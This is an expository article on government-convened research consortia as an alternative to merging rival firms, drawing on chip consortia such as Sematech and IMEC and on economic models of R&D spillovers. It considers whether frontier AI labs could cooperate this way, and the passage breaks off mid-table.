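# Government-convened research consortia as an alternative to merging rival firms

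## What a research consortium is, and how it differs from a merger

A research consortium is a group of separate firms, often competitors, that fund and carry out some research together while continuing to compete in the products they sell. Governments have convened consortia since the 1970s, mainly in computers and semiconductors, and usually because officials feared that a foreign industry was pulling ahead. If five companies each pay to solve the same technical problem, much of the money goes to duplicate work. A merger would stop the duplication by putting the firms under one owner, but it would also end the competition between them. Whether a state can get the benefits of combined research without merging the firms is an old question in industrial policy, and it has recently come to apply to artificial intelligence as well.

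Writers use "consortium" loosely, and a Government of Canada study of technology consortia found no formal definition in the business literature. Four facts are enough to tell most arrangements apart: who owns the assets, who employs the researchers, who owns the results, and whether the firms still compete afterwards.

### Five ways to combine research

In an information exchange, firms tell each other something about their plans or findings, and each then does its own research with its own people. The chip industry's technology roadmap worked this way. As Flamm (2009), in *Economic Impacts of International R&D Coordination*, describes it, American chipmakers and their suppliers worked out together which technologies the next chips would need, when each had to be ready, and which missing pieces could hold up the whole schedule. The first official edition came out in 1994. (Flamm, an economist,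 had been one of the officials who shaped US policy in this area, so the account is partly an insider's.)

A research consortium goes further, because its members also pay for common work. Sematech, the best-known American case, had 14 members, including Intel, IBM, AT&T and Texas Instruments. *The SEMATECH Consortium's Start-up Activities* (1989), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, describes it as a non-profit corporation with its own chip fabrication facility in Austin, Texas. Member companies filled many of its engineering posts with employees on loan, typically for two years. These engineers took what they learned back to their companies, which then used it to compete. Members of a consortium can also share much less. In Japan's VLSI project of 1976 to 1980, on chips with very large numbers of components, the five participating companies did most of the research in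 their own laboratories, according to the National Academies' *"Hybrid" Organizations*, an American survey of Japanese research bodies.

With a neutral research institute, the firms become customers of an independent body that runs shared programmes for competing companies but sells no competing product itself. The standard example is IMEC, in Leuven, Belgium. According to EEJournal (2011), companies invest in a programme, while IMEC puts up the building, installs the equipment, hosts the research and sells the results. No partner gets exclusive rights to those results, but each gets them earlier and for less money than it could alone, and can then develop them further in private. IMEC also makes exclusive arrangements, for instance with start-ups, outside the shared programmes.

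A joint company is a new firm that several existing firms own, with its own staff, assets and products. Rapidus, a Japanese chipmaker, is one example. Asia News Network's *New Japanese firm aims to start producing next-generation semiconductors by 2027* (2022) lists eight investors: Toyota, NTT, Sony, NEC, SoftBank, Denso, Kioxia and MUFG Bank. Rapidus differs from Sematech partly because its investors include a carmaker, a telephone company and a bank, which are hardly rivals in chips.

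A merger leaves one owner, one employer and one set of results, and the firms no longer compete with each other.

| Arrangement | Who owns the assets | Who employs the researchers | Who owns the results | Do the firms still compete? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information exchange | Each firm owns its own | Each firm | Each firm, apart from the information it passes on | Yes | US semiconductor roadmap |
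| Research consortium | Members own theirs; the consortium may run a shared laboratory | Largely the members, who lend staff | Members share them under an agreement | Yes | Sematech |
| Neutral research institute | The institute | The institute, which also hosts partners' staff | The institute, with rights of use for partners in a programme | Yes | IMEC |
| Joint company | The new company | The new company, sometimes with borrowed staff | The new company | Yes, except perhaps in the new company's own line of business | Rapidus |
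| Merger | The single owner | The single owner | The single owner | No | Renesas, for most of its two parents' chips |

Real cases do not always fit one category. In the early 2000s Hitachi and Mitsubishi Electric moved their chip operations, except for DRAM, the standard type of computer memory, into a new company, Renesas. Internet News' *Hitachi, Mitsubishi Consolidate LSI in Venture* reported that DRAM would go to Elpida, a joint venture of Hitachi and NEC. Sigurdson (2004), in *VLSI Revisited*, calls both Renesas and Elpida mergers. Both "joint venture" and "merger" are defensible labels, because the parents remained separate companies and went on competing in other goods, but one seller replaced two in the chips they had handed over. For a competition authority, or for anyone worried about concentrated power, that reduction in sellers matters more than the legal form.

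Selete, which eleven Japanese electronics companies set up in 1996, is formally a joint company but in practice a research consortium. One of its executives told a meeting of the National Academies that it does research on behalf of the industry. In 1971, with the domestic market about to open to foreign computers, Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) deliberately stopped short of merging the country's six computer makers. It sorted them into three pairs, and the firms in each pair were to work together while remaining separate companies, as IPSJ Computer Museum's *Three Groups of Japanese Manufacturers* recounts.

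### What a government adds

Firms can form a research consortium without a government to convene them. Firms in the United States formed the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC) this way in 1982, with almost entirely private money. The National Academies describe a persistent tension at MCC between its mission of long-term research and its members' wish for quicker commercial returns. Public money can ease that tension. *Living its legacy*, imec's own history of the institute, says company contracts bring in several times as much as the Flemish government's grants, but the grants pay for more fundamental work. imec's chief executive, Luc Van den hove, also said in CSIS's 2024 interview *Understanding imec* that the state's share goes to programmes that are still too early for industry to finance.

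The government's share of the cost varies. Congress gave Sematech $100 million a year, about half its budget. Accounts of the VLSI project differ. METI, the ministry that succeeded MITI, puts the public share at 29 billion yen out of roughly 73 billion, while Sigurdson reports that government and firms paid about 30 billion each. According to the National Academies survey, the state paid 60 percent, on condition that the companies repay it once they profited from the technology. By any of these figures, the members had a good deal of their own money at stake.

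Government funding also comes with conditions. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would not release funds until Sematech promised a detailed operating plan and agreed to spend at least a fifth of its budget on outside research, according to GAO's *Lessons Learned From SEMATECH* (1992). GAO nonetheless concluded that companies, not the government, should lead such a consortium, because they know best where their manufacturing is weak.

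A second contribution is legal cover. Rivals who meet to discuss their plans attract antitrust suspicion, and the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *SEMATECH* says American law discouraged joint research for that reason. In 1984, three years before Sematech was founded, Congress passed the National Cooperative Research Act, which the National Academies' *Securing the Future* (2003) describes as a partial antitrust exemption for consortia that register.

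Governments have usually set a deadline as well. MITI sponsored the VLSI project for four years and gave the Fifth Generation computer project a ten-year plan. Sematech had five years of expected federal funding and aimed to reach parity with foreign chipmakers by 1992 and leadership by 1993. With a deadline, members can measure their progress and know when the cooperation will end, which presumably makes it easier to agree to.

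Both the VLSI project and Sematech were also responses to a foreign threat. Sigurdson writes that the VLSI project grew out of the need to match IBM's next computer, and that it had only five core firms because only five Japanese companies made general-purpose computers. Sematech was a response to competition from Japan, and the VLSI project had done much to create the alarm about that competition. Sematech's recovery plan then became the model for Japanese consortia of the 1990s, including Selete, so each side's cooperation gave the other a reason to cooperate. However, *Competition and Cooperation* (2002), a comparison of the two projects, found that the way the firms competed in their ordinary business also materially affected how well they could cooperate.

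Few cases have all four ingredients. The IPSJ Computer Museum's *Start of the 5th Generation Computer Project for Knowledge-Based Information Processing* traces that project to a national wish to pioneer new technology and contribute internationally, with no particular foreign rival in mind. The Flemish government founded IMEC to build up microelectronics in a region that had no large chipmaker to protect.

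### Six cases

| Start | Case | Country | Members | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | VLSI project | Japan | Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba, plus two companies that some of them owned jointly | Techniques for making denser chips for the next generation of computers |
| 1982 | Fifth Generation project | Japan | Computer makers such as Fujitsu, the telephone companies NTT and KDD, and national laboratories, through a new institute, ICOT | A new type of computer for "knowledge-based information processing" |
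| 1984 | IMEC | Belgium | No fixed membership; chipmakers, suppliers and chip users from many countries buy into programmes | Smaller, faster and more efficient chips; a high-technology industry for Flanders |
| 1987 | Sematech | United States | 14 semiconductor and computer companies, with the Department of Defense as co-funder | Regaining the lead in chip manufacturing |
| 2022 | Rapidus | Japan | Eight corporate investors | Mass production of 2-nanometre chips by around 2027 |
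| 2026 | Noetra | Japan | SoftBank, Sony, NEC and Honda as core members; 44 investors in all | A Japanese AI model to serve as the basis for robots and other machines |

The two newest entries are joint companies, but the Japanese government has kept some open research alongside Rapidus. METI's *Basic Semiconductor Revitalization Strategy in Japan* pairs the company with a separate public research centre, LSTC, where universities, national institutes and firms are to work together. Noetra borrows staff much as a consortium does, and has built its research organisation around engineers seconded from its core members, other investors and a national research institute.

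### Chip-making terms

Five of the six cases concern computers or chips, so a few technical terms recur. *Process technology* is the full recipe for turning a wafer, a disc of silicon, into working chips. It is separate from chip design, which determines what the circuit does. GAO's 1989 report describes a recipe of more than 100 steps that builds up 8 to 20 patterned layers. A manufacturer can test the chips only at the end, so the yield, the percentage that work, largely determines the cost.

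*Lithography* is the step that draws the pattern. A machine shines intense light through a mask onto a light-sensitive film on the wafer, much as a photographer prints from a negative, and chemicals then etch away the uncovered areas. Finer patterns need light of shorter wavelength. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres (billionths of a metre). Air absorbs this light, so the process has to take place in a vacuum. Van den hove puts the price of one such machine at around half a billion dollars, which partly explains why chipmakers want to share the early work.

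A *pilot line* is a small production line on which engineers prove a process on real wafers before anyone pays for a factory. METI's plan for Rapidus shows a pilot line first, then a mass-production line.

The chip industry measures its progress in generations, or "nodes", named in nanometres. Sematech's three phases aimed for line widths of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.35 microns (800, 500 and 350 nanometres), and at that time the number referred to the lines on the chip. Today "2-nanometre" is only a label for a generation, and no feature on the chip has to be that size.

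### What a frontier AI lab does

A frontier AI lab is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models. Its central task is training. Engineers collect huge amounts of text, images and other data, and thousands of specialised chips adjust the model's weights, the numbers inside it, until it predicts that data well. Engineers then train it further to follow instructions, work through problems and refuse dangerous requests. Staff test the result, and the company sells access to it. The lab also runs many smaller experiments around each large training run. Most never become products, but staff learn from them how to train a good model, and this knowledge is perhaps the nearest thing an AI lab has to process technology.

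The largest cost is computing: chips, data centres and electricity. Researchers' pay and data are further costs. Noetra's plans give an idea of the sums, although it is a newcomer and not a frontier lab. It plans to open a computing centre with about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin processors in June 2028. The industry ministry has promised 387.3 billion yen, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan to provide aid for domestic AI development project* (2026). News On Japan's *METI to Provide 1 Trillion Yen to SoftBank Alliance and Others* gives an expected total of up to 1 trillion yen.

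### Why the question arises for AGI

Several frontier labs are openly trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people. They do much of the same expensive research in parallel and in secret, so the old argument about duplication applies to them. A newer argument, about safety, is that labs may cut testing or caution if they fear a rival will get ahead, which is known as racing. Merging the labs would end the race between them, but it would leave one owner in control of what might be an extraordinarily powerful technology. A research consortium looks like a middle course, and Japan has already tried something like it for ordinary AI models. Asia Times links the decision to fund Noetra to worry in Tokyo that fast progress in the United States and China could harm Japan's industry and national security.

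That worry puts Noetra in the same position as the VLSI project and Sematech, whose members were behind and knew which competitors they had to catch. A consortium of frontier labs would instead be made up of the leaders. The closest precedent is IMEC, whose programmes include Intel, TSMC and Samsung, but those companies joined to share the cost and risk of research that none of them could take on alone. The frontier labs would need some other reason to accept a common programme. That reason might again be a foreign competitor, or it might be the danger of the technology itself, which did not bring the members together in any of the six cases.

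## Why rivals share research, and when sharing makes them do less of it

A firm that pays for research rarely keeps all the benefit. Engineers change employers, suppliers carry techniques from one customer to the next, and competitors take products apart to see how they work. Economists call the benefit that reaches other firms without payment a spillover. Spillovers weaken a firm's reason to do research, because some of the money it spends makes its competitors stronger. If rivals decide together how much to spend, each can take account of what its work is worth to the others, and they may do more research. They may also agree to do less. In the standard economic model, the outcome depends on how large the spillovers are.

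### A model with two firms

The model comes from d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988), in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, who had Japan's VLSI project and the American MCC in mind among other examples. Two firms make the same product. The more they sell between them, the lower the price:

P = a − bQ

Here Q is total output, a is the price at which sales would fall to zero, and b measures how quickly the price drops. Before any research, a unit costs A to make. Research by firm 1 lowers its own unit cost by x₁ and also lowers firm 2's by βx₁, where β, a number between 0 and 1, is the spillover. Firm 2's research works the same way in reverse, so that firm 1's unit cost becomes

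A − x₁ − βx₂

A cost reduction of x costs the firm γx²/2, which means that twice the reduction takes four times the money.

The firms first choose their research and then, knowing each other's costs, choose how much to produce. The solution starts from the second step. If each firm picks the output that earns it most, given what the other produces, firm 1 sells

q₁ = [(a − A) + (2 − β)x₁ + (2β − 1)x₂] / 3b

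and earns bq₁², less the cost of its research. The term (2β − 1)x₂ carries most of the argument. Firm 2's research helps firm 1 by lowering its costs, and hurts it by turning firm 2 into a cheaper competitor. The help outweighs the harm only if β is greater than one half.

When the firms choose research separately, each goes on until a little more would cost as much as it adds to the firm's own profit. Since the firms are identical, they end up at the same level:

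x = (a − A)(2 − β) / [4.5bγ − (2 − β)(1 + β)]

When they choose jointly, they also count the effect of each firm's research on the other's profit. The weight on a firm's research is then (2 − β) + (2β − 1), or 1 + β, and the level becomes

x = (a − A)(1 + β) / [4.5bγ − (1 + β)²]

The second figure is larger than the first exactly when 1 + β exceeds 2 − β, that is, when β exceeds one half.

With b = 1, γ = 4, a − A = 18 and a spillover of 0.2, each firm's research is 18 × 1.8 / (18 − 2.16), or about 2.05, if the firms choose it separately, and 18 × 1.2 / (18 − 1.44), or about 1.30, if they choose it jointly. The table adds a spillover of 0.8 and a third arrangement in which the firms also set their output together.

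| Arrangement | Research per firm, β = 0.2 | Total output, β = 0.2 | Research per firm, β = 0.8 | Total output, β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate research, separate sales | 2.05 | 13.6 | 1.36 | 13.6 |
| Joint research, separate sales | 1.30 | 13.0 | 2.20 | 14.6 |
| Joint research, joint sales | 1.48 | 9.9 | 2.54 | 11.3 |

At the low spillover, firms that choose their research jointly do less of it. Much of each firm's gain from research comes from taking sales from the other, so both are better off if both hold back. Profit per firm rises from 38.1 to 39.1, while buyers get fewer units at a higher price. At the high spillover, firms that choose jointly do research that neither would have paid for alone, which raises profit per firm from 42.8 to 43.9 and benefits buyers too.

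The bottom row is the model's closest equivalent to a merger. At β = 0.8 the combined firm does the most research of the three and produces the least, both because it has no competitor who would pass the savings on to customers. The theoretical case for a consortium over a merger is that it achieves much of the extra research without the loss of output. This holds only for high spillovers. At low spillovers, firms that cooperate in nothing come closest to the research level that would be best for buyers and sellers taken together, as d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) made clear in an erratum that reversed part of their original ranking. Even these firms fall well short of it. The best level in the example is about 3.3 per firm at the low spillover and 6.8 at the high one, and the shortfall is an argument for public money under any of the three arrangements.

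### Coordinating spending and sharing results

The table holds β fixed, but a consortium usually changes it. Members who work in the same laboratory or read each other's reports learn far more than outsiders do, and in the erratum d'Aspremont and Jacquemin treat fully integrated laboratories as the case β = 1. Rivals can coordinate, by deciding jointly how much research each will do, and they can share, by giving each other the results. They can do either without the other.

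Kamien, Muller and Zang worked out the combinations in *Research Joint Ventures and R&D Cartels* (1992). Goeree and Hinloopen restate a two-firm version, with numbers chosen for teaching, in *Cooperation in the Classroom* (2005). The price is 40 minus total output, and a unit costs 25 before research. Research lowers a firm's unit cost by the square root of the spending it can draw on, which is its own if results stay private and both firms' combined if they share everything. In the table, the gain to buyers is the most they would have paid for the goods minus what they did pay.

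| Results | Spending decisions | Research spending per firm | Cut in unit cost | Profit per firm | Gain to buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private | Separate | 18.4 | 4.3 | 23.0 | 82.7 |
| Private | Joint | 3.5 | 1.9 | 28.1 | 63.3 |
| Shared | Separate | 1.8 | 1.9 | 29.9 | 63.3 |
| Shared | Joint | 9.2 | 4.3 | 32.1 | 82.7 |

Sharing without coordination cuts research spending the most, by nine tenths, because each firm knows that its discoveries will lower its competitor's costs as much as its own, and that it will receive the competitor's discoveries anyway. Coordination without sharing again produces the truce described earlier. When the firms do both, each gets the same cost reduction for half of what it spent alone, because together they spend 18.4, as much as each spent alone, and both use all the results. Buyers do as well as before, and the firms keep what they save by not duplicating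 work. Kamien and colleagues reach the same ranking more generally. They find that a venture that shares results but leaves spending to each member slows technical improvement and raises prices. A venture that shares results and coordinates spending gives the largest combined benefit when firms compete in output, and in most cases when they compete in price.

The rule that cooperation helps only when the spillover exceeds one half applies to firms that coordinate their research without changing how much of it spills over. In an industry with little spillover, cooperation may still benefit the public if the firms actually share their results with one another.

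d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's 1988 model adds up the firms' cost reductions, while Kamien and colleagues' model adds up their spending. This difference affects how far to trust the 1988 model. With γ = 4, a single firm pays 8 for a cost reduction of 2. In the 1988 model, two firms that share everything can each pay 2 for a reduction of 1 and add the two together, getting the same result for a total of 4. The model thus assumes that competitors never discover the same thing twice, which is odd because the main argument for sharing research is that it reduces duplication. Partly for this reason, Amir (2000), in *Modelling imperfectly appropriable R&D via spillovers*, considers the model's validity questionable when spillovers are large. The threshold of one half does not depend on this assumption, since it appears in both models.

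Firms' enthusiasm for cooperation is a poor guide to its public value. In the classroom example, coordinating their research spending is worth 5.1 to each firm when nothing leaks and only 2.2 when everything does. Burr, Knauff and Stepanova (2013), in *On the Prisoner's Dilemma in R&D with Input Spillovers*, prove that throughout the Kamien, Muller and Zang model firms gain most from coordination at zero spillover, where it cuts research most, and gain nothing from it at a spillover of one half. They attribute this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party's best move leaves all of them worse off. If neither firm in the classroom example did any research, each would earn 25.0 instead of 23.0, but a firm that stopped while the other continued would be worse off. Customers benefit from the research that firms do because of this dilemma, and Burr and colleagues suggest that competition authorities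 should be less tolerant of coordinated research where little leaks.

### Free riding, and the need for researchers at home

Both models assume that firms do as much research as they agree to do. Members of a real consortium can break the agreement by sending a weak team to the joint laboratory or withholding their best ideas. Contributing less than one's share while still benefiting from the shared research is called free riding, and the third row of the classroom table shows the loss it causes.

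Irwin and Klenow's *High-tech R&D subsidies* (1996) gives a formula that shows why each Sematech member had an incentive to let the others pay. A member's useful research equals its own research spending plus θ times the consortium's whole budget, where θ measures how useful the joint work is to that member. The government matched the dues of Sematech's 14 members, so if every member paid one more dollar, the budget rose by 28 dollars and each member gained 28θ. All came out ahead as long as θ was above roughly 0.04. If only one member paid the extra dollar, the budget rose by two dollars and that member gained only 2θ. Since members went on doing most of their research in-house, Irwin and Klenow infer that θ was well below 0.36. A dollar paid to Sematech therefore bought the payer less than 72 cents' worth of useful research, compared with a full dollar's worth if it spent the money on its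 own work.

Each member thus wanted the others to pay. Irwin and Klenow conclude that a consortium meant to save its members duplicated work needs a minimum contribution, which Sematech had. They distinguish this purpose from a second one, committing members to spend more on the kind of research that leaks most. A consortium of the first type lets members spend less in total, and since they profit from the saving they should need no subsidy. For the second type a subsidy matters a great deal, because firms can simply stay out and let others pay. (Their estimates for Sematech fit the first type better.)

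Free riding has a natural limit, however, because a firm that closes its own laboratory may soon be unable to use anyone else's results. *Absorptive Capacity* (Cohen and Levinthal, 1990) defines the term in its title as a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, take it in and apply it commercially. Firms acquire this ability largely by doing related research themselves. A rival's half-page description of how it made a process work may be useless to a newcomer but very useful to an engineer who has spent two years trying and failing to do the same.

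This changes the effect of spillovers, which the two-firm models treat only as a discouragement to firms that choose separately. Cohen and Levinthal (1989), in *Innovation and Learning*, show that spillovers can also encourage research, because the more there is to learn from competitors, the more a firm gains from keeping staff who can learn it. They use a survey of research managers and spending data from 1,719 business units in American manufacturing in the mid-1970s. In chemicals and in electrical equipment, a category that includes semiconductors, units spent more on research where spillovers were larger, other things being equal. The finding just missed statistical significance under one of their methods, and they do not present it as a direct test. It does suggest that the most pessimistic prediction in the classroom table, the fall from 18.4 to 1.8, is too pessimistic for industries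 where knowledge is hard to absorb.

Joining a consortium costs a firm more than its dues, because it must also pay its own staff to make use of the joint results. Some duplication therefore remains however well the joint laboratory works. *The Allocation of Resources to Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D* models firms that do joint research and their own research at the same time. In the model, each kind makes the other more productive, and two competing firms do between 20 and 80 percent of their research jointly. Cohen and Levinthal note that cooperative ventures have been more common in industries with mature technology than in fast-moving ones, and think the cost of absorbing results may be part of the reason. If so, AI is a hard field in which to start a consortium, although the leading labs do have the staff to understand each other's work.

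### Where the assumptions fail

The model assumes two equal firms, which fits neither chipmaking nor frontier AI. Sematech's members ranged from IBM to much smaller chipmakers, and its work was more useful to some than to others. Frontier AI labs are fewer, and so closer to the model in number, but a lab that is ahead has more to give away than to receive. *Research Joint Ventures Cartelization with Asymmetric R&D Spillovers* finds that a firm with a low spillover rate prefers competition to a venture that shares and coordinates research if its competitor's rate is high, presumably because it already learns much of what it wants without joining. With more than two firms, it also matters who joins. Kamien and Zang (1993), in *Competing Research Joint Ventures*, find that several rival ventures can lead to lower prices than a single one covering the industry.

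Chipmaking comes fairly close to a case where research only lowers costs. Much of process research goes into raising yield, which makes the same chip cheaper, though a new generation of chips also does things the old one could not. AI labs do some cost-cutting research, such as finding ways to train an equally good model with less computing, but they compete mostly on what their models can do. *Cost-Reducing and Demand-Creating R&D With Spillovers* treats research that cuts costs separately from research that raises demand, and finds that, under some conditions, larger spillovers in one kind lead firms to do more of the other. If that carried over to AI, labs that pooled their methods for cheap training might use the savings to pursue new capabilities faster.

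The models assume there is no winner-take-all prize. Both firms sell something at the end, and a firm that does less research has higher costs but stays in business. Suppose instead that one firm wins a prize worth V, and each firm's chance of winning equals its share of their combined spending. If the firms choose their spending separately, each spends V/4, or half the prize's value in total. If they choose jointly, they spend as little as possible, because one of them collects V in any case. Sharing results is even less attractive to whichever firm is ahead, because every useful finding it passes on lowers its own chance of winning.

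This assumption has held reasonably well for chips, since a manufacturer that reaches a generation late loses money but can usually still sell what it makes. For AGI it is the most doubtful of the four. Nobody knows whether the first company to build AGI would gain a lasting lead or others would catch up within months, and the labs will act on their expectations, which may be wrong. The models also include only the gains of buyers and sellers. If the research itself endangers other people, an agreement to do less of it could have a benefit that neither model includes.

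Sharing and coordinating research gives a good result only if the firms still compete on the product afterwards. In the classroom numbers, the combined gain of buyers and firms is 128.6 when the firms do everything separately and 146.9 when they share and coordinate their research. If they also fix output, the gain falls to 125.0, less than when they do everything separately, even though research spending rises to 12.5 per firm. Students at the University of Amsterdam who played this version produced an average of 5.6 units each, when their costs implied 7.0. In an experiment by Suetens (2008), *Does R&D cooperation facilitate price collusion?*, players also colluded more on price in periods when they had made a research contract. Hinloopen, Martin and colleagues (2024), in *Spillovers from legal cooperation to non-competitive prices*, found that legal cooperation in one market can lead to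 high prices in another, most readily when competition is neither very weak nor very strong.

There is also evidence from real companies, which have lawyers and might be more careful than laboratory players. Sovinsky and Helland found that after a change in American antitrust policy, the probability of joining a research venture fell by an average of 33 percent among computer and semiconductor manufacturers, which is consistent with some ventures having served to collude. Chipmakers can reduce the danger by limiting joint work to manufacturing methods and designing their products separately. Research and products are harder to separate for AI labs, because the same training run can be both the experiment and the next product. An agreement about which runs to carry out is therefore close to an agreement about what to sell and when.

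## How members decide what to share and what to keep

The members of a research consortium have to agree where their joint work stops. The joint part is called precompetitive research, and rivals agree to share its results because each still has to do its own work to turn them into products. In practice, the members negotiate the boundary based on what each of them already knows and plans to sell, so an engineer cannot tell from an experiment alone whether it is precompetitive.

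What members consider worth keeping secret can also change as they talk. When Sematech's members began to discuss their manufacturing problems, they often found that they had been protecting similar trade secrets, according to GAO's 1992 report. A secret that every competitor already has is worth nothing, but a company cannot find out which of its secrets are like this without revealing something. Public money also influences what members agree to share. *DRAM Scam*, a hostile account of Sematech in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, says the White House was willing to fund commercial technology as long as it was "generic" enough to count as precompetitive. A company that wants a subsidy therefore has a reason to apply that label loosely.

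### Four tests

Members most often decide by how far the work is from becoming a product. In 1989, GAO reported, Sematech's federal advisory council praised goals that were "far enough removed from the product end" for members to cooperate, yet near enough to be useful in a commercially significant time. Members can share work on materials or methods that nobody will sell for some years, and keep back whatever they are about to put into production. But only the company knows its own launch plans, so it can call a project close to market when it would rather not share, or present nearly finished work as long-term research to get public money.

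Sharing only research that is too far from the market can fail to make members more competitive. Britain's Alvey programme, a five-year response to Japan's Fifth Generation project, funded precompetitive research some way from the market. In *Government-Sponsored Collaborative Research to Promote Information Technology*, Ray (1993) reports that the programme strengthened the country's research base, but that its evaluators called its effect on competitiveness the major disappointment. Ray adds that Japanese firms generally avoided sharing knowledge close to market, even in their government's projects. When a project was close to commercial use, they tended to divide it into self-contained modules.

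Another approach is to share generic knowledge, which is useful to any manufacturer, and keep what is specific to one firm. For example, members might share research on why particles stick to a wafer but keep the temperatures and timings used in their own factories. Webre (1987), in *The Benefits and Risks of Federal Funding for Sematech*, a study for Congress, argued that chipmakers neglected generic manufacturing research because imitators could easily take the results. They spent only 10 to 15 percent of their research money on manufacturing. If imitators could take the results anyway, chipmakers should have lost little by sharing them. However, Ham, Linden and Appleyard (1998), in *The Evolving Role of Semiconductor Consortia in the United States and Japan*, point out that engineers often master a manufacturing step by experiment, without a full scientific explanation, and struggle to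 repeat it on other machines. Much of the valuable knowledge is therefore specific. A member can also meet its obligations by explaining a technique in general terms and leaving out the settings that make it work.

Members can instead limit their joint work to the machines and materials that all of them buy, while each keeps to itself how it combines those machines into a process. This rule is easier to apply, since everyone can see whether a project concerns a machine for sale. But a large member can still press for the machine that its own next factory needs. The rule also doesn't fully separate shared from private knowledge, because part of the process comes with the machine. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan describes equipment and materials as having become platforms for process technology, and whatever chipmakers teach a supplier can reach every later customer, including foreign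 ones.

The narrowest form of sharing covers only standards and roadmaps, such as the size of a wafer, the fittings between machines, and the date by which a technology should be ready. Each company decides how to meet them and need not share its methods. The industry had ended up with ten different systems for carrying 200-millimetre wafers between machines. For the 300-millimetre generation, two consortia, Selete in Japan and the American-based I300I, agreed to accept only two systems. Ham and colleagues thought some members might agree to a standard but keep ordering custom machines. Webre feared a worse abuse, in which members write a standard around their own proprietary technology so that other companies' equipment no longer fits.

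### How Sematech's agenda changed

Sematech's planners first considered making memory chips for sale. According to Reason, they dropped the idea because the remaining American memory makers did not want a new competitor, and because IBM feared it would have to buy the chips if nobody else did. The plan that went to Congress in 1987 was to develop manufacturing processes together. Sematech would research new techniques, prove them on a production line running day and night, and adapt them so members could use them for many kinds of chip. The members expected to spend more than 80 percent of the budget inside the consortium.

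To start quickly, Sematech borrowed processes from two members. IBM supplied the technology for a 4-megabit DRAM, and AT&T supplied the technology for a 64-kilobit SRAM, a faster type of memory, along with engineers and partly finished wafers. The SRAM line produced its first complete chips in March 1989, three days ahead of schedule. But AT&T regarded the technology as proprietary, so Sematech could not share the process flow, the detailed sequence of steps, with the other members. Sematech's chief operating officer told GAO that members would therefore gain nothing from further improvements in the yield.

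Other companies were cautious too. William Spencer, a former head of Sematech, recalls in the National Academies' *A Lesson About Precompetitive Collaboration* that one engineer's employer had told her to "listen, don't talk, and lock your file cabinet." In the National Research Council's *The U.S. Experience*, Gordon Moore of Intel gave another reason for the slow start, which was that some members had joined to receive the next generation of technology and others to do joint research on manufacturing. Members also found they could do little to improve manufacturing without running a factory at full volume, which a consortium with nothing to sell had no reason to do.

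In 1989 the members cut back the work on IBM's memory chip. In May of that year Sematech reorganised around individual machines, with less emphasis on making wafers from beginning to end, which its members already did for themselves. An internal study had found that the members planned to buy less than 40 percent of the equipment for their advanced factories from American suppliers. According to GAO's 1990 report, American companies' share of world sales of lithography equipment fell from 71 percent in 1983 to 29 percent later in the decade. Sematech gave priority to rescuing American equipment suppliers and dropped its work on testing, assembling and packaging chips.

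According to GAO, outside contracts took about 48 percent of the 1991 budget, while Ham and colleagues, using another GAO report, put the share above 60 percent. By 1992 the consortium was using only about 60 percent of its factory's capacity. GAO thought that if the consortium had studied the suppliers' problems at the start, it might have built a cheaper factory designed to test individual machines.

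Accounts differ on why Sematech shifted from process work to helping suppliers. GAO stresses the suppliers' decline, while Ham and colleagues mainly blame chipmakers' refusal to share process technology critical to their market success. The decline explains why suppliers needed help, but the secrecy seems necessary to explain why members gave up so much of the process work they had just built a factory for. Sematech did find one way around the secrecy. It paid Hewlett-Packard to develop new test chips for the next phase, on the understanding that all members would receive the process flow, which was easier to agree to share because none of them owned it yet.

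### Why suppliers were easier to work with

A chipmaker and a company that makes etching machines do not compete for customers. The spread of results discourages rivals from doing research together, but the supplier makes money when results spread because it wants to sell the improved machine to every chipmaker. The chipmakers all need the machine to work, and each would otherwise test it separately. Many suppliers were also too small to build their own clean rooms. Sematech developed common test methods and a model of what a machine costs over its whole life, including maintenance. Intel estimated that the model had helped cut the operating costs of one etching tool by more than half.

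Suppliers still worried that what they revealed in Austin would reach competing equipment makers. Sematech responded by moving most equipment projects to the suppliers' sites and generally letting them own the resulting patents. Chipmakers had to share information too, and in June 1990 the members agreed to tell their main suppliers about their strategic plans and how the machines performed in their factories. When GAO interviewed executives at 26 suppliers, 23 said relations had improved.

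### Who gets the new machines first

Selling the improved machine to any chipmaker lets non-members free ride. The president of VLSI Research, a market research firm, warned GAO that Sematech would face this problem unless members received specific competitive benefits. One such benefit was early access to equipment that Sematech had funded. According to Reason's *No Thanks For Sharing*, members had a "right of first acceptance" and could get the equipment six to nine months before non-members.

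T.J. Rodgers, who ran the non-member Cypress Semiconductor, puts the delay at a year in *Semiconductor Subsidies Tried and Failed*. He writes that he learned of it when his engineers called from a trade show to say they had been refused access to an advanced silicon etcher. In his account, the scheme was aimed at Japan but also hurt American companies whose taxes helped pay for it. He also complained, in Reason's *The New Mr. Chips*, that members had free use of Sematech's steppers, lithography machines that cost about $2 million each.

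Rodgers was an interested party, and one of his claims is doubtful, at least for later years. He says Cypress could not afford the dues, which were 1 percent of chip sales with a minimum of $1 million. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that Cypress earned $34.2 million in 1991 on revenue of $286.8 million, so membership would have cost it a little under $3 million a year. Cost was a real obstacle for smaller companies, and most of the ten non-members that GAO questioned gave it as their main reason for staying out. The ten reported slight benefits at most, although five of them thought Sematech was helping the American industry as a whole. Horrigan's study, reviewed in *SEMATECH Revisited*, found some evidence that non-members gained from Sematech's technical announcements.

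The delay of six to nine months gave members a substantial advantage, because a new generation of chips came out about every three years and the delay covered a sixth to a quarter of that time. Nobody seems to have measured how much it hurt outsiders. A head start is a sensible reward when members pay for everything, but it is harder to defend when taxpayers pay half.

### What the contract says

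A consortium's members turn the line into contract terms, which deal separately with what each company brings and what they produce together.

| Term | What it settles | Examples from chip consortia |
|---|---|---|
| Existing results | Whether a member that brings in its own technology gives it to the others | AT&T let Sematech run its process but withheld the process flow from other members |
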